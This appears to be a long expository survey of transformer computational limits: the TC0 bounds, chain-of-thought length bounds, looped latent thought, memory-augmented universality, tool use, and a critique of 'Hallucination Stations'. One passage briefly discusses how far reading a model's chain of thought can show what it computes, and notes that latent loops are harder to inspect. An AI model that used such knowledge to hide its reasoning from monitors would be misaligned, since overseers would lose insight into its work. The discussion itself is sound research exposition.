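All the TC0 results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the prompt grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers that repeat a block of layers more times for longer prompts, so that their depth grows with the logarithm of the prompt length n. They proved that this depth is enough to recognise any regular language, which is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. Tracking the five cups is an example, because they have only 120 possible arrangements. Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a route joins two points on a map.

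Logarithmic growth is very slow, so ordinary models already have enough layers for many inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a 32-layer model can recognise regular languages in strings of up to 107 tokens, and an 80-layer model in strings of up to about 440,000. By these figures, each doubling of the length requires about four more layers. The 80-layer model could also handle maps with up to 2.1 billion points.

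Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a network with a fixed number of layers would need its width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to recognize hard regular languages. In training experiments on such languages, the depth that networks needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length, so in this case the theory matched what the networks could learn.

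A logarithmic number of layers, each equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth, still gives a circuit of only logarithmic depth. Most researchers expect that to be too shallow for the spreadsheet problem, in which each cell may depend on the one before it.

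## What writing out intermediate steps adds

A person would fill in the spreadsheet's cells in order, and a language model can do the same by writing down each value before working out the next. This is the simplest kind of chain of thought. It lifts the limit on sequential steps, but the model has to generate more tokens to carry out the extra steps.

### One result per token

Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers, so no later layer can use a result that first appears in the top layer. If the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom, and every layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

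Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row with the ball under A, and the prompt lists four shuffles. The model writes the new arrangement after each one:

| Pass | Next shuffle in the prompt | Latest arrangement | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap positions 1 and 3 | ABCDE | CBADE |
| 2 | Move the last cup to the front | CBADE | ECBAD |
| 3 | Swap positions 2 and 5 | ECBAD | EDBAC |
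| 4 | Reverse the row | EDBAC | CABDE |

The ball ends up in position 2. Each pass only has to find the latest arrangement and the next shuffle, then combine them, which takes no more layers for the 4,000th shuffle than for the fourth. A modest vocabulary can include a separate token for each of the 120 possible arrangements.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, computing one gate per token. The network's information about each position includes the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the rest of the layer applies the gate to them. A spreadsheet with 500 cells, each a single AND, OR or NOT of earlier cells, therefore takes 500 tokens.

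That proof builds the circuit for one prompt length into the network, so it needs a different network for each length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) constructed one network that handles every length. It imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so its tokens record what the machine wrote and which way it moved. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the model recovers the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up all the moves so far, finding the last time the machine was in the same place, and looking up what the machine wrote then.

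### How far each number of steps goes

Merrill and Sabharwal measured the power of a chain of intermediate steps by how its length grows with the prompt length, n. The table combines their results with later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta report.

| Steps the model may write | What it can do | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | No known gain | TC0, as for one pass |
| About n | Recognise every regular language, including the five-cup problem | Roughly n² time |
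| About n² | Decide whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets | Roughly n⁴ time |
| Any polynomial in n | Solve every problem in P | P |
| No limit | Compute anything a program can compute | The same |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain of logarithmic length stays within L, and Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0. For a prompt of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 yes/no tokens can form only about a million different chains. A shallow circuit can examine all of these in parallel and find the real one by checking that each token is what the network would have written after the previous tokens. Short chains can still help a particular model, since writing "Nicolas Chopin" before looking up his birthday can save it a layer or two.

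The abilities in the table come from explicit constructions, so they hold even if TC0 equals P. Only the claim that a single pass couldn't do the same depends on the classes being different. With fixed-precision numbers, even that claim is proved for some tasks without this assumption. A single pass is then limited to AC0, which can't compute parity, while a model that writes out a linear number of steps can.

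The equivalence with P requires idealised attention and two small changes to the standard transformer. One stops each position from attending to itself, and the other lets a layer normalise selected parts of its input. These assumptions look fairly harmless. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary soft attention and log-precision numbers can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps.

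### Steps that cannot be skipped

A chain as long as the input takes a lot of computation because each new token attends to all the previous ones, so doubling the chain's length roughly quadruples the computation. Developers would like to shorten these chains, but several proofs limit how far they can.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied transformers with hard attention, as in Hahn's proof about parity. Their bounds don't depend on unproved assumptions. Apart from constant factors, they are:

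| Task | Steps required | Steps known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Route on a map with E one-way streets and V junctions | E log V | E log V |

Writing down the map takes about E log V symbols, so all four tasks need chains at least about as long as their input. The ordinary school method of multiplication takes about N² steps, while a method based on the Fourier transform takes about N log N. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is about a million steps compared with about 10,000.

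The proof extends Hahn's argument to the tokens of the chain. Once some input bits are fixed so that they draw the heads' attention, each token depends on only a constant number of the other bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, we can fix those bits too. This determines every token in the chain, including the answer, but leaves many input bits unfixed, and flipping any one of them changes the parity without changing the answer.

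The same method shows that the intermediate tokens need to carry results. A hard-attention model that writes only filler dots before its answer cannot compute parity with any polynomial number of dots. This is mildly reassuring for people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought, since it limits what a model could work out while writing filler text. But the result covers only certain tasks and an idealised kind of attention.

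These bounds are for the worst case and don't apply to all transformers. Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention network computes parity with no intermediate steps, although its weights didn't come from training. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could solve any of these tasks with a short chain that is also practical to learn.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, used a different idealisation. They cut the text at an arbitrary point and let only a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of tokens from before the cut influence what comes after. Finding a route on a map again needs a linear number of steps. So does deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, although an attention head that averages all the bits can do this in one pass. Parity needs no steps, because a one-bit summary can carry the running parity across the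 cut. Which tasks need many steps therefore depends on the theory, and a lower bound in one theory is weak evidence about a real model unless experiments support it.

Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used grew roughly linearly with input length on the majority and map tasks, and on a third task about finding matching triplets of numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when the token budget was too small. Both models often used far more tokens than the bounds require, so their chains could be shorter by a constant factor.

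For chains of lookups, such as finding a person's father's father's father, the proved bounds are easier to misread. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) shows that a single hard-attention layer needs exactly one written step per lookup. Peng and colleagues proved that a single soft-attention layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) steps for a long enough series of lookups in a table of n entries, where H, d and p are the number of heads, their dimension and the bits per number. The constant in their proof is 1/100, so for one layer the size of Qwen-2.5-7B's, the bound doesn't reach ten steps until the table has about 57 billion entries. Neither result covers a network with several layers, which can do some of the lookups within a pass.

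### One long attempt or many short ones

A system can run many short chains in parallel and take a majority vote instead of writing one long chain. This works well when each attempt is better than chance. If independent attempts at a yes/no question are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time.

But voting can't supply sequential steps that every attempt lacks. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied maps with two separate road networks, where the model has to decide which of two destinations the starting point connects to. One chain of polynomial length can solve this by exploring the map. The accuracy of a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length stays close to 50% if TC0 doesn't contain L, because each short chain fits into a shallow circuit and the vote adds only one majority gate.

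A simplified example shows how quickly the number of runs needed can grow for longer chains. Suppose the route has 20 forks, each with a short branch and one twice as long, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. A run with just enough tokens for the shortest route reaches the destination only if it guesses right at every fork, which happens about once in a million runs. Otherwise it runs out of tokens and picks one of the two possible destinations at random. Its answers are right about 50.00005% of the time, so a majority vote would need about 1.8 trillion runs to be right 90% of the time, while a single run with twice as many tokens always succeeds.

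Checking greatly reduces the number of runs needed. A run that reaches the destination can output its route, so a program that looks for a valid route would need only about 2.4 million runs, though this is still much worse than doubling the length of a single run.

Mirtaheri and colleagues proved an exponential gap of this kind for a family of maps they call bridge graphs. When each run is nearly one and a half times as long as the shortest route, the number of runs needed for a vote to succeed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. A single run slightly more than twice as long as the shortest route almost always succeeds. The proof treats a chain of thought as a search that can only move outward from places it has already found. This is a plausible description of how transformers explore maps, but nobody has proved that transformers can't do better.

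The experiments used small transformers trained for the task and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both had a range of chain lengths in which shortening the chains slightly required a large increase in their number. Long chains still aren't the better choice for every task, because attention takes more compute per token as chains get longer.

### Looping instead of writing

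A model can also gain sequential steps without writing anything. A looped transformer runs its internal numbers through the same layers again. Coconut, a related design, feeds back one list of numbers at each step where an ordinary model would write a word. Researchers call both methods latent thought.

A knockout tournament with 1,024 players, in which the stronger player always wins, has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds, because the matches in each round can take place at the same time. A model that writes one result per token needs 1,023 tokens, while a looped model can compute the results of a whole round in each loop and finish in ten loops, if its network is large enough to hold all the results.

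Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved in general that the number of written steps depends on the size of a computation, and the number of loops on its depth. Under standard assumptions about complexity classes, looping (latent thought) can therefore solve more problems than written steps can when both get the same number of iterations and that number grows like a power of log n. Ten loops can still involve a lot of arithmetic, because each loop reprocesses the whole text, whereas a written step reuses stored results from earlier tokens. Xu and Sato argue that a loop nevertheless takes about as long as a written step, because loops make better use of parallel hardware.

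In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) found a similar trade-off for questions that split into a tree of smaller ones, such as which US state has the lowest highest mountain. If TC0 and NC1 differ, log n written tokens aren't enough for trees with n nodes, but n tokens are. A transformer can do without the tokens if it has about as many layers as the tree has levels. The extra layers produce the answer faster, but a much smaller network can handle the same tree by writing out the steps.

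The one proved advantage of written chains over loops is that they can estimate how many solutions a problem has, even where counting them exactly would be intractable. They do this by sampling possible solutions, which works because models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The looped models in Xu and Sato's comparison are deterministic and can't do this, so the advantage comes from randomness and might disappear if a loop had random numbers. A more practical advantage is that people can read a written chain without the further analysis needed to interpret the numbers inside a loop.

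### What happens in trained models

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly got about 20% right, the same as random guessing. Models that learned to write out the arrangement after each shuffle solved the task, even with very few layers.

Such chains also give a model more information during training, which could explain the improvement without any gain in sequential steps. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the same running results at each position without feeding them back in. On the tasks they expected to be inherently sequential, these models did worse than those that could use what they had written. (The test for the written chains was whether a model predicted every token of a correct chain, so the models didn't have to recover from their own mistakes.)

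Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the running parity after every bit, or after every second or third bit, but not when the chains were much shorter. Writing filler dots instead of results helped far less, even when there were more dots than input bits.

Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses, then tested ready-made language models on five standard benchmarks. In one condition the models had to answer within 32 tokens, or 64 for competition maths and 256 for code. In the other they could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The tests used 800 questions per benchmark and 164 for code. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with written reasoning.

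| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23%, 91% | 17%, 84% | 74%, 79% | 91%, 91% | 74%, 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14%, 74% | 5%, 63% | 69%, 71% | 82%, 86% | 52%, 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40%, 94% | 32%, 87% | 82%, 84% | 95%, 95% | 62%, 85% |

The gains in maths were large and grew with the number of steps a problem needed. On competition maths, the largest model's accuracy without reasoning fell from 46% on problems with one equation to 15% on those with seven or more. With reasoning, it stayed between 83% and 88%. The gains on the school problems were still 60 to 65 points after the names and numbers were changed, so the models weren't just reproducing memorised answers.

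Kurtulush had predicted that reasoning would hurt performance on knowledge and science questions, but it didn't. Reasoning did lower the smallest model's coding score by 29 points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

These results fit the idea that written steps help when the work is sequential, but they don't separate this effect from others. The reasoning condition allowed far more computation as well as intermediate results, and the models may have seen some of the knowledge and science questions in training. The paper also loosely labels the maths benchmarks P-complete. That term applies to problems whose instances can be arbitrarily large, and a typical GSM8K problem has two to eight steps.

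### "Only" more text

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are still transformers that produce one token per pass. It does not follow that the limit on a single pass applies to the whole chain.

A sequence of shallow passes can do what no single pass could, so the conclusion doesn't follow, even though the premise is right that each pass is as shallow as before. In the cup example, each pass handles at most one shuffle, but together the passes can follow any number of shuffles. The text serves as the model's working memory, and later passes compute with what earlier passes wrote.

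The one-pass limit still holds if a model writes only logarithmically many tokens, fills a chain of polynomial length with dots, or votes among many chains of constant length. Anyone applying the limit to a reasoning model has to show that the model fits one of these cases, and a model that writes long chains recording actual intermediate results fits none of them.

The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Written steps make that easier in some cases. For parity, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with written steps than without them. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of 7 × 26, which a model can work out as 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7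 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model that has only learned single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition could therefore solve problems unlike any in its training data.

But either a person has to show the model how to break the problem into steps, or the model has to discover this itself. In many of the experiments above, researchers designed the chains by hand. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gradually lengthened a model's chains on their map task, which suggests that models can discover some of the procedure themselves.

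The proofs also assume that every step is correct. A real model can write a wrong intermediate result and build on it. Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of such errors can stay bounded, grow steadily or grow exponentially, depending on the procedure.

Some problems are too hard for any chain of reasonable length. If P ≠ NP, no chain of polynomial length solves an NP-complete problem on every input. For some harder problems, the same limit is proven without that assumption. For example, perfect play in chess on boards of any size, without the rules that end long games in a draw, takes exponential time. Even a chain of unlimited length can't solve the halting problem.

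Problems in P can be out of reach too, because the prompt and the chain must share a finite context window. In a window of 256,000 tokens, a procedure that writes n tokens for a prompt of length n works for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The limit falls to 505 tokens if the procedure writes n² tokens, and to 63 if it writes n³.

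## What memory and tools add

The context window limits written reasoning because a model can compute only with text it can still read. Storage outside the window removes this limit and, in theory, lets even a weak model run any program. Tools have a more practical benefit, since a model can write a few dozen tokens and have a code interpreter carry out millions of exact steps.

### Why a fixed window makes a finite automaton

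A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. A language model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton if it always picks the most likely token, because the window has only finitely many possible contents.

No finite automaton can check whether brackets balance in texts of every length. Suppose one has 1,000 states and reads a run of opening brackets. By the 1,001st bracket, it must have been in the same state after two different counts, say 400 and 900. From that state it processes the remaining text the same way in both cases, so if it accepts 400 closing brackets after 400 opening ones, it also accepts them after 900. Adding states only increases the length at which this error occurs.

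The same argument applies to a laptop, which has a fixed amount of memory unless someone adds more, yet nobody concludes that laptops can't check brackets. The size of the memory is a more serious concern, because a window of 256,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds only about half a megabyte.

### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that outside storage removes the cap for an existing model, without any change to its weights. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The storage was a dictionary, a list of named entries whose values the software can read and overwrite. A short program ran the following loop:

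1. Fetch the prompt stored under the name "op" and fill in any stored values it refers to.
2. Send the prompt to the model.
3. Find instructions in the model's output, such as "set entry 42 to 0", and update the dictionary.
4. Stop if "op" now contains the word "halt". Otherwise, start again.

To prove that this system can run any program, Schuurmans had it simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any program written on its tape. The machine, U15,2, has 15 states and two tape symbols. The dictionary has an entry for each tape position and one called "i" for the machine's current position. Each state has its own prompt.

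In state A, for example, the machine leaves the current symbol unchanged and moves right. It then switches to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. Suppose the machine reads a 0 at position 42. The software inserts the 0 into prompt A, and the model has to select the branch of an if-then statement that applies. The correct output sets entry 42 to 0, adds one to "i" and puts prompt B into "op".

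Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans made the model deterministic, ran all 29 and got the right output each time. Every step of every computation uses one of these prompts, so the simulation is exact however long it runs.

The model contributes very little to the computation, however, since a table with 29 rows could replace it, and 13 of the 29 cases appear with their answers in the worked examples at the start of every prompt. Even so, Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable results from if-then-else statements.

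### Feeding the text back through the window

Schuurmans had limited the surrounding software to simple text matching and counting, but it still did part of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed the dictionary in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). Their model reads the first two symbols of a long string and writes its output at the end, then the window moves along by one symbol. This is a Lag system, a type of machine that Hao Wang described in 1963.

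With the rule "move the first symbol to the end", the string ABC becomes BCA and then CAB, so every symbol eventually passes through the window, however small it is. Other rules change symbols as they pass, which lets the string serve as a Turing machine's tape.

If the model writes exactly one symbol per step, the unread part of the string never grows, so the system's memory is limited to the length of its input. Writing two symbols in certain cases lets the string grow and makes the system universal. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the universal Turing machine U15,2 into 2,027 rules and found a single prompt that got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply all of them correctly.

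This removes the separate memory, but the system still needs storage outside the window for the growing string, and ordinary software to move the window along it. A chatbot normally adds each new token directly after the text it has just read, but here the new token may go millions of symbols away. Cui, Wei and He argue in *Position* (2026) that the Turing completeness of transformers relies heavily on such context management.

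### Universal before training

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the system to 1,857 rules and repeated the proof with Llama 4, whose weights are public. Outsiders could no longer check an earlier version because Google had retired the Gemini model it used. An automated search found a prompt that listed all the rules and led Llama 4 to apply every one correctly.

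They then did the same with untrained networks that had random weights. An encoder learned to represent each of the system's 249 symbols as a list of numbers, and a decoder learned to turn the network's output back into symbols. The network between them stayed frozen. They tried three architectures, including attention networks, with 30 random initialisations. Every run succeeded once each symbol was represented by 64 numbers.

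The random network may not contribute much to the result. With the halt symbol included, the learned code contains 16,000 numbers, while about 15,000 bits are enough to write down what all 1,857 rules output. The code therefore has ample room to store the rules itself.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't make it universal. They also argue that models' failures at planning or logic can't come from an inherent computational limit, because a suitable prompt exists for any computable behaviour. That is a fair reply to the claim that some computable tasks are beyond any system built on a language model. But the argument assumes this special loop and unlimited storage, and the required prompt may be impossibly hard to find.

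The result for untrained networks shows that universality is weak evidence of ability. A random network can't answer a question in English or add two numbers unless someone builds a code that makes it do so. Because random networks and the best commercial models are both universal, universality can't explain what the commercial models do well. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours, is also universal in a slightly weaker sense, but that doesn't make it useful for drafting a contract.

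### One network and inputs of any length

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single transformer is not Turing complete, even with unlimited chain of thought. This seems to contradict the positive results for written reasoning because the assumptions differ. The positive results let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the length of the text, while Qiao and colleagues first fix the number of digits and then allow inputs of any length.

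The sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different answer for every number of ones. If a network stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, the codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to zero. Beyond some length, the network can no longer tell all these sums apart. The same argument applies to any task in which repeating part of the input keeps producing new answers.

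For unlimited precision they have weaker results. In a network with L layers and an input of n tokens, changing one token before the last changes the network's output by at most

C·(ln n)^(L−1)/n,

where C depends only on the network. This resembles Hahn's bound for parity. If the model must prefer each token it writes by some fixed margin, it will therefore fail on long arithmetic problems, where a single digit can change the answer.

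Without the margin, training provably has zero probability of producing a network that does arithmetic correctly at every length, assuming that training spreads its results smoothly over all possible weights. The proof also requires the number of different chains the model may write for an input to grow more slowly than roughly √n. Whether an unlimited-precision transformer can be Turing complete without such conditions is still open.

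The positive half of the paper concerns agents, each made up of one transformer that decides what to do next, another that does it, a memory, and a few simple tools for reading and updating the memory. For any Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues can construct an agent that reproduces it step by step, using numbers of fixed precision. Applying this construction to a universal Turing machine gives a single agent that can run any program. The comparison favours the agent because it has unlimited memory and software to manage it.

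Another experiment tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The agent chose an operation, software fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and software wrote it back. The software did no arithmetic. At 30 operations, the agents beat single responses by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air.

On short expressions the agents did no better and sometimes did worse. With GLM-4.5-Air, the loop cut mathematical errors from 341 to 126 but raised badly formatted or unfinished responses from 11 to 90. The results are more likely due to the loop giving the model one small calculation at a time, because thirty operations are far too few for a theorem about unlimited lengths to explain them.

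### What a code interpreter adds

A code interpreter also does the calculation. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that this expands the range of solutions a model can produce. They were responding to a theory that reinforcement learning on text alone only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already write.

The first proof uses a random oracle, a box that returns a random m-bit string for each new question and repeats its answer if asked again. A model without access to the box has to guess the string that a model with access can look up, so its chance of producing the same solution is smaller by a factor of 2^m, or about 10^77 for a 256-bit string.

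The proof is correct, but a code interpreter isn't a random oracle. It follows published rules, which a model could in principle follow in writing. The argument fits a search engine better, because the model may have no way to work out what the search will return. Lin and Xu also say that the tool makes possible some solutions that had zero probability before. Their proof shows only that some solutions rise above a chosen probability threshold, since a guess without the tool already has a tiny chance of being right.

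Their second argument, about length, applies much better to an interpreter. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking each number in writing takes at least ten million tokens, more than fit in a context window. For any token budget, some problem is therefore large enough that the program fits but the same procedure written out step by step doesn't.

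This argument accounts for tokens but not running time. A few lines of code can try every setting of 100 yes/no variables, but at a billion settings per second the program would need about 40 trillion years. The comparison also assumes the data are already available to the program. If a model has to write a million matrix entries into its code, the call is no longer short.

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and compared it with the text-only model on competition maths. AIME is an American contest with 30 problems a year, and Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 especially hard problems. The table shows the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

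| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| AIME 2025 | 52% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 36% | 51% | 68% | 82% |

On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python solved about 79 of the 512 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and failed to solve about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did. On the AIME tests, the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems.

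Python also raised scores by about 9 points on the problems least suited to computation. In one example, the model had to count the pairs of side numbers, up to 100 each, for which a certain polygon exists. It derived an equation by reasoning and then used a program to test all 10,000 pairs.

The tool probably accounts for much of the gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the model with Python had also received extra reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu point to earlier findings that such training on text alone doesn't raise the success rate over many attempts. More tool use doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When they rewarded the model for calling Python earlier, average calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

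### Fifty digits times fifty digits

Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding up 50 rows. At ten tokens per product, a model writes 25,000 tokens before it starts adding the rows, and one uncorrected error can make the answer wrong.

To multiply two 50-digit numbers with a code interpreter, the model writes one line of code that computes and prints the product. The interpreter does the arithmetic exactly, but the model still has to copy 100 digits into the program and about 100 from its output. At three digits per token, each copy takes about 34 tokens.

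Multiplication lies in TC0, so none of the circuit limits makes a tool necessary for it, but in practice models struggle without one. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones that way. Written steps help, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

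Language models struggle even with addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution.

### Needing a tool and merely having one

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that models need tools for tasks with many exact steps. In their main test, a model must turn one arrangement of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, twelve models got 17% to 42% right with written reasoning and 76% to 94% with an exact solver. Without the solver, accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model.

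They attribute the decline to the transformer architecture, partly because training Llama 3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. This is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Their own capacity bound allows one attention layer to distinguish about 2^18,425 states, while 16 items have only about 2^44 arrangements. The puzzles can also be solved easily by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order for the target. Chain-of-thought theorems show that a transformer with suitable weights can follow such a procedure for any number of steps, given enough room to write.

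Guo and colleagues say that "necessary" in their paper's subtitle means necessary for reliable results with the models they tested. They note that the solver did better at every depth they measured. They also call the gap an upper limit on the benefit of tools, because their solver never made a mistake. Even with its help, the models failed on 6% to 24% of the puzzles because of errors in formatting, reading or copying.

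Merely having access to a tool can make a model perform worse. Lin and Xu's proofs assume that a model with a tool can do everything it could do before, by not using the tool. This is true in principle, but Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Get in the Way* that many models behave differently. They asked six models 500 easy questions, then repeated the questions with a related but useless tool available, such as a weather lookup for a question about weather instruments.

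With a tool available, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer without the weather tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none, so the problem isn't inherent to language models.

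A short instruction that tools are optional, and that the model may answer from its own knowledge, raised the average to 88.0%. But it also reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B used tools on questions that required them, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

Some models call tools too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) counted an average of 0.93 unnecessary calls on questions that needed no outside help. Making tools available lowered accuracy on these questions by 3% to 14%.

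### What tools leave in place

A code interpreter removes the limit on sequential depth and makes exact arithmetic routine. A search engine can supply facts that the model lacks. The model still cannot solve undecidable problems such as the halting problem, because a model with an interpreter is itself a program.

A tool also doesn't help if the request leaves out something essential. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that when different tasks lead to the same prompt, some error remains however large or well trained the model is. In the paper's example, a patient's pain can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Pain levels of 0.41 and 0.49 both become a 5, so a model that sees only the 5 can't tailor the treatment to each.

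They conclude that language models can't be universal problem solvers "through prompting alone". This qualification matters because a human doctor who saw only the number 5 would face the same limit. Both the doctor and the model could reduce the error by asking the patient another question.

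## The claim that agents cannot do or check complex tasks

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that agents built on language models can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or check one another's work on such tasks. The six-page paper compares the number of operations a model performs with the number a task requires, and concludes that the model must fail if the task requires more.

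The principle is sound, since a job that needs a million steps can't be finished in a thousand. It is harder to work out how many steps a task needs and how many an agent can take, and the paper gets both numbers wrong.

### Three examples and a theorem

Attention compares every token in a prompt with every other. If the prompt has N tokens and the network represents each as a list of d numbers, this takes on the order of N²·d operations. Sikka and Sikka use that figure as the total number of operations needed to run a model. They also report that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt when measured on their system, regardless of the prompt's content.

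They give three examples of tasks that can exceed this budget:

- **Listing strings.** There are n^k strings of k tokens over a set of n tokens, so listing them takes about n^k steps.
- **Multiplying matrices.** The school method takes about n³ steps for two matrices with n rows and n columns.
- **Checking another agent's work.** To verify that a route through n cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with every other route, and there are (n − 1)!/2 of them.

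Theorem 1 generalises from these examples. If a prompt of N tokens contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". (Strictly, O(n³) means *at most* about n³ steps, which is also true of sorting a list. Sikka and Sikka evidently mean tasks that need at least that many.)

Sikka and Sikka use "hallucinate" in an unusual sense. They accept that a model may give the right answer to a task that exceeds its budget, but they still count this as a hallucination because the model was right by accident. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the user gets a wrong answer.

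### What one pass really costs

Llama-3.2-3B represents each token as 3,072 numbers. For 17 tokens, N²·d is 17² × 3,072, or about 888,000. The measured figure is about 123,000 times larger.

Most of the difference comes from the model's 3.2 billion parameters. A pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 17 tokens take 2 × 3.2 billion × 17, or about 109 billion, operations. This number grows in proportion to N, and it exceeds the computation needed to compare tokens until the prompt is tens of thousands of tokens long.

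A constant factor, however large, doesn't affect an argument about what happens as N grows without limit. But N is limited in a real model, and this one has a window of about 131,000 tokens. The estimates below add the work on the parameters to the work of comparing tokens in all 28 layers.

| Prompt length N | N²·d | Operations in one pass | N³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.9 million | 109 billion | 4,913 |
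| 1,000 | 3.1 billion | 6.6 trillion | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 31 trillion | 2,400 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

A single pass of this small model performs more than N³ operations for every prompt that fits in its window. Since n is smaller than N, a task that needs n³ steps never needs more than a single pass performs, and the simplest case of Theorem 1 never arises.

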